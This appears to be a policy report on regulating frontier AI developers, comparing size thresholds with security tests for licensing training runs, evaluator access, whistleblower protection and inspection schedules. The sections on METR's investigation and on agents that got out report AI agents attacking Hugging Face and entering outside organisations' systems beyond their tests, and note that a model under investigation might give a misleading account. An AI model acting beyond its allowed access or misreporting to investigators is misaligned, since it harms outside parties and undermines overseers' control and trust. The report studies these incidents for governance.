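The terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. According to a safety researcher in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

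OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, trade secrecy or security, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A compulsory security test would make the security excuse much stronger, because a developer could say that admitting outsiders put its licence at risk. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to show, as part of the test, that they can safely admit vetted examiners.

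Evaluators also add to the number of people a developer has to vet, and thieves may target them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The precautions that the companies discussed with evaluators included having staff watch them work and banning them from working at two developers at once. If there were only three developers, that ban could leave almost nobody outside government with current knowledge of more than one.

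It is too early to judge the results. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but its list of publications does not attribute the reviews to the team inside the company. Transluce's assessment is a six-week pilot, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Earlier voluntary reviews have a better record than a sceptic might expect. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

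### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation so far followed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. The team published its findings and the terms of its work on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

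The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The team could study what the agents did and how they reasoned, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's repairs or how training had produced the behaviour. An inspector running a security test would want to know about the safeguards and the breach first.

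The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for data.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. An inspector could use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over most of its records.

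The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them and pick out a small number of excerpts to read. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. The team took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, which few independent researchers could afford.

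OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed the published report to include 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had more than 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust the team on this, which is much better than having to trust OpenAI.

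The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and they say this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. METR made a similar admission about its cross-company report, for which it offered companies a "silent exit" and sometimes left out an unflattering claim. Fewer developers would make this pressure worse, because an evaluator that offended one would have fewer others to work with, or none if there were only one developer.

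Stricter security would not necessarily prevent such an investigation, and the main obstacle would be getting permission. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, at about four bytes a token, they would total 26 gigabytes. Transferring them out would take about two and a half days, even at the illustrative limit of one megabit a second used earlier for an SL5 enclave. Investigators could also work inside the enclave, as METR's team worked inside OpenAI.

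Some of the evidence reached the public without OpenAI's permission because the agents had attacked another company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face published its own forensic analysis and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, which would have been preferable. But outsiders can't see an accident that stays inside a sealed network, so the law would have to require developers to report it.

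### Government testers and independent researchers

The British and American governments have tested models before release by agreement with the developers. Britain's AISI examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, which then signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). Access has since deepened. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models without some safeguards and let it see the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve its defences.

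AISI could do this work without taking a copy of the weights, so a security requirement would not have to prevent it, but a rule based on nationality might. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person anywhere, which as written included the British government's testers. A training law that limited access to American citizens would shut out one of the most experienced groups of outside testers unless it made an exception for them.

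Independent researchers have much weaker access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. More than 350 people signed a supporting letter.

The results have been modest. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical locks on AI systems to study them. It thought the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which copyright law could not fix. In March 2025 Longpre and others proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models and a shared way to send them to every affected developer. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, commit not to retaliate against approved outside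 evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. The code is voluntary and doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for.

None of these steps gave an American researcher a right to test a frontier model. If one company closes a researcher's account, the researcher can still test its competitors' models, but this protection also shrinks as the number of developers falls.

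Researchers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they rarely see everything. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases omit the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model to see how it came to behave as it does. A security test would still allow this research if developers that passed could publish weights, but a ban on publishing weights would end it for new models.

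### Staff who speak out

Employees often know what an inspector should ask about. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute shows how easily the same disclosure can be both a leak and a safety complaint. A security test would lead every developer to tighten its rules against leaks.

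The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff responsible for serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to act. Neither law lists private evaluators among the people staff may tell.

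A security test could improve this position by making poor protection of weights illegal, so the 2016 Act would protect more complaints about it. Congress could also state that a confidential report to a vetted examiner never counts as a security violation.

### Two laboratories that check each other

Nuclear weapons designers cannot publish their work for outsiders to check, so the United States relies partly on two laboratories that do the same job. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

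The country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so nobody can settle an argument about a warhead by testing it. Instead, the laboratory directors report every year on the condition of the weapons in their care. Federal law requires each of them to appoint a "red team" to challenge the assessment, and it must include experts from the other laboratories. (A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts.)

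In the 1980s, physicists at Los Alamos were able to challenge claims made by a rival laboratory, Livermore, but the public learned of the dispute mainly through journalists and leaked documents. Livermore was developing a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, described it to officials in Washington much more optimistically than the results justified. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, wrote letters to correct him, but the laboratory's director would not send them, and Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. The Los Alamos physicists, who had the clearances and understood the experiments, argued that Livermore's instruments were exaggerating the laser's brightness.

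A second laboratory also helped settle how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. Los Alamos and Livermore, which compete with each other, reported on the question in 2006. JASON, a panel of academic scientists with security clearances, reviewed their work and agreed that most types of core would last at least a century. JASON published an unclassified summary, so without seeing the designs, the public could read a conclusion that both laboratories and an outside panel had checked.

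Two AI companies would probably check each other less well than the two weapons laboratories do. The government owns both laboratories and pays them to review each other's work, while AI developers compete for customers and would be reluctant to show a rival their methods. The laboratories aren't fully independent of each other, since the University of California managed both until 2006. A National Research Council committee judged in 2015 that their reviews worked well, but that the laboratories had too few chances to compete on complete designs.

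The case suggests that two developers are the minimum, and that two are enough only if the law requires them to review each other and a cleared panel with no stake in the result can examine both. Three would be safer, because a regulator could publish totals without exposing any one company, a third developer could help settle a dispute between the other two, and a dismissed employee would have two other developers to apply to. One historical example cannot establish the exact number, but it does not support a test that only one developer could pass.

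### What inspectors can replace

Inspection can make up for most of what stricter security hides from outsiders. Examiners with legal powers could read code, transcripts and access logs, test unreleased models and hear confidential complaints. They would see more than any independent researcher sees today, and more than METR could see at OpenAI. To make this possible, the law has to give them access that the developer cannot narrow and the right to publish their conclusions with limited redactions.

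Inspectors are a much poorer substitute for missing developers. They can compare three companies with each other, but if there is only one, they have no competitors to compare it with. They can protect an employee who complains, but they can't offer that employee similar work elsewhere. They also lack a rival's commercial reason to look for mistakes and its experience of building the same kind of system in another way. Inspectors tend to check what their rules require, whereas a researcher with an ordinary account, or a competitor, may try something the rules don't cover.

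## Size or proven security as the criterion

Lawmakers have so far sorted AI developers by size. They measure the computation in a training run, the company's revenue or its spending on AI, and they impose duties on companies above a threshold.

### Thresholds in law and in Congress

| Law or bill | Computation | Money | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | Publish a safety framework, including how the company protects unreleased weights; report serious incidents |
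| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 | The same | Similar, with faster incident reports and a filing on ownership |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | 10^26 | A revenue test for "large" developers | Similar, plus outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | 10^26 | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Framework, audit and registration; the higher tier also needs a licensed assessor |
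| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | 10^25, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | None | Notify the Commission, assess serious risks, provide adequate cybersecurity |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that the state laws share most of their definitions, and that the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act largely copied them. At that time, in June, Illinois's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature. By August, ARI counted three states with such laws.

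All five are coverage thresholds that determine which companies must complete paperwork before training. None limits what a company may train once it has done so. The closest any comes to requiring permission is the ownership filing in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. Under the federal bill, a large developer that trained without filing would pay $10,000 a day. For the 116-day run in the earlier illustration, the total would be $1.16 million, about 2 per cent of the chip rental.

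The FRONTIER Act could come closer to a security test through rulemaking. Within 180 days, a new Commerce Department official would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and those requirements must cover the protection of unreleased weights. The official could therefore require a minimum level of security. A large developer that fell short would face fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply, but it would not need approval before starting a training run.

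An emergency order from the commerce secretary suspending a developer's work could likewise depend on whether that developer has put specified security measures in place. The condition would apply only to that developer.

The official may raise its thresholds but never lower them. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation a given capability requires, thresholds that can only rise will miss more and more of the dangerous models.

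### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best argument for using size. It proposes applying frontier rules to large companies as a whole, with a threshold such as $1 billion in annual spending on advanced AI research, either in the previous year or planned for the current one.

Part of their case is that training computation has become a poor measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line that California was then considering. Computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include a failed run that engineers restarted, or the computation that produced artificial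 training data. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning but does not mention failed runs or artificial data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules for individual models would not cover some of the worst failures, because those failures are not properties of any model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems. The two compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight.

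Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They concede that their approach would then be insufficient and say they have no very good answer.

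The argument for a spending trigger concerns which companies to regulate and leaves open what the rules should require, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. A spending trigger suits that purpose because it spares small companies, but using it as a condition for training would exclude them. A company that spends $200 million a year would be exempt from the rules under a $1 billion coverage threshold, but under a $1 billion eligibility test it could not train at all.

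One law can therefore use both criteria. It can require developers above a certain size, or preferably those planning training runs above a certain scale, to prove that their security is adequate before they train.

### What developers promise

Size could also serve as the test itself if large companies were reliably more secure. There is little public evidence on whether they are, and most of it is what developers say they will do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies, and all but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, included measures to protect model weights. Some of the policies have changed since.

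| Developer | Promised protection for weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against states that target it specifically |
| OpenAI | A list of practices, such as layered defences and audits, with no security level named |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 for models with dangerous biological or hacking skills, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that automate it |
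| Microsoft | Against most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| Magic, a start-up | Measures drawn from RAND's report, meant to stop criminals and eventually states |

The small company in this table promises about as much as the large ones, but a company doesn't have to act on its promise until one of its models becomes dangerous enough to trigger it.

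Developers can also narrow their promises. Anthropic (2026) reports in its changelog that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the newsletter AI Lab Watch, the exception applies to many employees, and Anthropic presumably added it because it could not meet the old wording in time. A hacker who takes over such an employee's account would benefit from the same gap.

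Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better, whatever other developers do. For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate research, it recommends that every developer adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but says Anthropic cannot commit to this unless others do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that an earlier version of the policy promised a pause if the required protections were not ready. Google DeepMind also says that the whole field must take on SL4.

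These two companies have an interest in saying that they need not move first, but they could still be right. AI Lab Watch, a critic of both, makes the same point. It argues that the highest security would slow a developer so much that companies will adopt it only under a coordinated requirement. It adds that a company cannot easily prove its security level, so each has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners. Compulsory inspection would help with both problems.

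### What they have achieved

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and nobody has published the assessments.

There is some evidence that leading developers lack the required security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, a kind of weakness that companies seldom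 exaggerate, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. The evidence on OpenAI comes from the press report and Rosen.

If the report is right, two companies with billions of dollars in revenue have roughly the protection that a well-funded start-up might buy, and both would fail an SL4 test. So large size is not enough for high security. Many small developers probably do worse, but this is unconfirmed because no comparable assessment of one is public.

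A company's security depends only partly on how much money it has. Rosen says that improving security would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which can slow research. A company in a close race can have enough money for these measures and still reject them because of the delay.

Large companies also have security weaknesses because of their size. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of being bribed, blackmailed or hacked. If all 50 people at a small company have access, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 5 per cent. If 3,000 people have access, it is 95 per cent. A large company that limited access to 100 of its staff would reduce the chance to about 10 per cent. For this risk, how a company controls access matters far more than its headcount or revenue.

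### Agents that got out

The largest developers also had trouble containing their AI systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The 44 incidents in METR's cross-company report, which also covered Google and Meta, fall into a wider category that need not involve outside computers.

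These incidents were failures of containment. The models acted on outside systems while their weights stayed on the developers' machines, and the public accounts describe no theft of weights. A developer could pass a weight-security test and still have such an accident. An output cap, for example, would not stop a short attack script.

The two problems share some remedies. A test network with no route to the internet confines an agent and removes one path for a thief. An inspector could reasonably treat an escape as a reason to re-examine a developer's networks, but not as proof that the weights were exposed. The incidents are also further evidence against treating a developer's size as a sign of care, since OpenAI and Anthropic had ample money to isolate a test environment.

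### Four laboratories

Suppose four laboratories want to train frontier models. Two are large, spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, and two are small. In each pair, one has demonstrated SL3 and the other has ordinary office security. Suppose also that the yearly risk of theft is 5 per cent for a secure laboratory and 30 per cent for an insecure one, and that thefts are independent. If the aim is to prevent the theft of weights, the criterion should admit the two secure laboratories and refuse the others.

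| Rule | Who may train | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly excluded | Chance of a theft in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | All four | Both insecure ones | Nobody | 56% |
| Size test | Both large ones | Large, insecure | Small, secure | 34% |
| Security test | Both secure ones | Nobody | Nobody | 10% |
| Must be large and secure | Large, secure | Nobody | Small, secure | 5% |
| Security test for large ones only | Both secure ones and the small, insecure one | Small, insecure | Nobody | 37% |

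A size test would exclude small, secure laboratories and admit large, insecure ones. The second mistake is worse, because a large laboratory would qualify every year however often its defences failed.

The last row shows the problem with combining a security test with the revenue thresholds now in law. If only large companies had to take the test, a small, insecure laboratory could train freely, and the risk would be higher than under the size test. The law could avoid this by applying the test to anyone who plans a training run above a set scale, regardless of revenue.

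Requiring both size and security gives the lowest risk. Someone who wants few developers would not consider it a mistake to exclude the small, secure laboratory. But a stricter security test could reduce the risk as much without excluding that laboratory. If both secure laboratories cut their yearly risk to 2.5 per cent, the chance of a theft would also be about 5 per cent.

Inspectors make errors, and test attacks don't reveal every weakness. Suppose secure laboratories pass 90 per cent of the time and insecure ones 20 per cent of the time. The chance of a theft under the security test then rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Inspectors would have to pass about 49 per cent of insecure laboratories before the chance reached the 34 per cent of the size test.

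The example assumes that a small, secure laboratory can exist, which the strongest objection to a security test denies.

### If only the largest can afford to pass

Defending against the most capable states may cost so much that only the largest companies could do it. A security test would then admit the same companies as a size test, but it would require a great deal of inspection.

A security test can have nearly the same effect as a size threshold. Suppose no developer can spend more than a third of its total budget on security, the share that Ladish guessed for SL5. A developer then needs a budget at least three times the cost of the required level. If SL3 costs $10 million a year, the minimum budget is $30 million. If SL5 costs $1 billion a year, a figure invented here, the minimum is $3 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill sets its higher tier, for very large developers,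 at $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so an SL5 test would pick out nearly the same companies.

This is a serious problem for a test at SL5 and a much smaller one at SL3. The choice of level may affect the number of developers more than the choice between size and security does. A test that requires enough security to stop Chinese intelligence would probably exclude small companies, at least at first.

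Even then the two tests would differ, because a large company can fail a security test. According to the reported assessments, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would pass at SL4 today, while both would pass any size test that a legislature is likely to write. The threat of failing gives an incumbent a reason to spend money on security. A size test gives no such reason, and the FRONTIER Act's measure of AI spending counts spending on chips and on security equally.

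Under a published security test, an excluded company would also know how to qualify. It could raise money for a defined set of controls, rent space in a certified building, or wait for suppliers to make the equipment cheaper. As costs fell, more companies would pass without any change in the law. Under a size threshold, an excluded company could qualify only by growing, which is hard to do when it is barred from the market.

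The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models lacks this advantage. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. A secret security test would lose most of what distinguishes it from a size test.

### Matching the requirement to the model

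A single security level for every frontier model would be too strict for some and too lax for others, so most proposals require stronger security for more dangerous models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each. It bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

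Anthropic and Google DeepMind both call for about SL4 once AI can automate AI research. A legislature could start such a scale with that requirement, since two of the companies it would regulate have already put it in writing.

Anthropic adds a qualification that would complicate the law. It would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible system of joint rules, so countries inside the system would not need to defend against one another. If the United States and China both joined, the requirement would fall sharply. The idea is sensible in principle, but a government would need great confidence in the system before lowering the requirement.

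Scaling also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers costly protection. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to any rule triggered by a model's dangerous properties. The regulator could weaken this incentive by doing its own testing and by requiring the higher level of protection for any model that nobody has tested properly.

### Everyone who passes, or a fixed number

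A government could license every developer that meets the security standard, or issue a fixed number of licences, say three. A fixed number appeals to people who worry about racing, because cheaper security could otherwise let the number of developers grow to ten or fifteen. It also lets the regulator plan how many inspectors it needs.

The difficulty is choosing the three. An auction would favour whoever expects the most profit. In the entry model described earlier, a licence was worth up to $3 billion a year, and a rich company with mediocre security could outbid a careful one even if both had passed. Issuing licences in order of application would favour the incumbents, which would be ready first.

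Security measurements are too crude to rank applicants by, although doing so sounds fairer than ranking them by size. Suppose testers make 20 attacks on each of two equally secure developers, and every attack has a 5 per cent chance of success. The developers' scores will differ 69 per cent of the time, so if the two were competing for the last licence, luck would often decide which of them got it.

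A fixed number would also make licences hard to take away. If only three developers held licences, withdrawing one would remove a third of the country's frontier companies, and officials would look for reasons not to. The holders would have a strong incentive to lobby against a fourth licence. Under open admission, licences have no scarcity value, so withdrawing one has less effect, and admitting a newcomer doesn't use up a place.

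Because the test is meant to prevent theft, it makes sense to admit every company that passes. Fixing the number of companies requires a separate argument that the limit itself makes people safer, and by enough to justify excluding companies that have already shown they can protect their models.

### How often to retest

Security weakens as companies hire people, open new buildings and change software, so a licensed developer can become insecure between inspections. If each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of catching a lapse, the average lapse lasts half an inspection interval before the first inspection, plus another quarter of an interval because inspections sometimes miss it. That comes to nine months with yearly inspections and four and a half months with inspections every six months.

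The shorter interval therefore cuts the time each developer spends insecure by about 3.75 per cent of a year. At the theft risks used above, that lowers the yearly chance of theft by a little under one percentage point. If a stolen model did $10 billion of harm, the shorter interval would prevent about $94 million of expected harm a year per developer, and the extra inspection would cost $10 million. The yearly schedule would be cheaper only if a theft did less than about $1.1 billion of harm, or if the extra inspection cost more than about $94 million.

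The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to report at least every six months on the largest developers it covers, and would let the government order another report after an incident or a major change. ARI would also allow unscheduled examinations after an incident or a whistleblower's complaint. Its standards could become stricter in each cycle but could never allow a smaller margin of safety than before. That would stop incumbents from lobbying to weaken the standards, though it assumes that the first version was not needlessly strict.

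### When nobody passes

Perhaps no developer would pass a test that required SL4 today. If five incumbents each had an independent one in five chance of passing, all five would fail about a third of the time. Their chances are not independent, because they buy similar chips and face the same shortage of vetted specialists, so all five would probably fail more often than that.

The government would then have to stop all new frontier training or relax the rule. Stopping would protect future models, but foreign developers would continue training theirs. ARI leans toward stopping in individual disputes, since it would halt development while the adequacy of a protection is in question. Relaxing the rule would let companies keep working, but if they expected it, they might never invest in the security needed to meet the original rule.

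A simple game shows when that fear is justified. Two equal developers share $10 billion in profits, and strong security costs each of them $2 billion. Without a security test, a developer that pays for security alone also loses $2 billion of business to its faster rival. With a test, a developer that fails while the other passes is barred from training. If both fail, the government lets both train.

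| | Profit without a test | Profit with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay for security | $3 billion each | $3 billion each |
| Neither pays | $5 billion each | $5 billion each |
| Only one pays | $1 billion for the one that pays, $7 billion for the other | $8 billion for the one that pays, nothing for the other |

Without a security test, each developer does better by not paying for security, whatever the other does. Anthropic describes this collective problem. With a test, each does better by paying, even though both know that the government would give way if both failed. This incentive holds as long as one of them might pass.

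The incentive to pay for security breaks down if the developers agree to fail together, which is easier with two than with ten, or if none of them can reach the required level. It also breaks down if the government exempts single companies. If a developer that failed could always get a waiver and keep its $5 billion, paying for security would again be a losing choice.

A legislature can avoid much of this by phasing in the levels. It could soon require SL3, which the leading companies are reportedly close to reaching, and set a date several years away for SL4, with provisional licences for developers still working towards it. If no developer had reached SL4 by then, lawmakers could postpone the requirement for all of them at once, in public and for a limited time.
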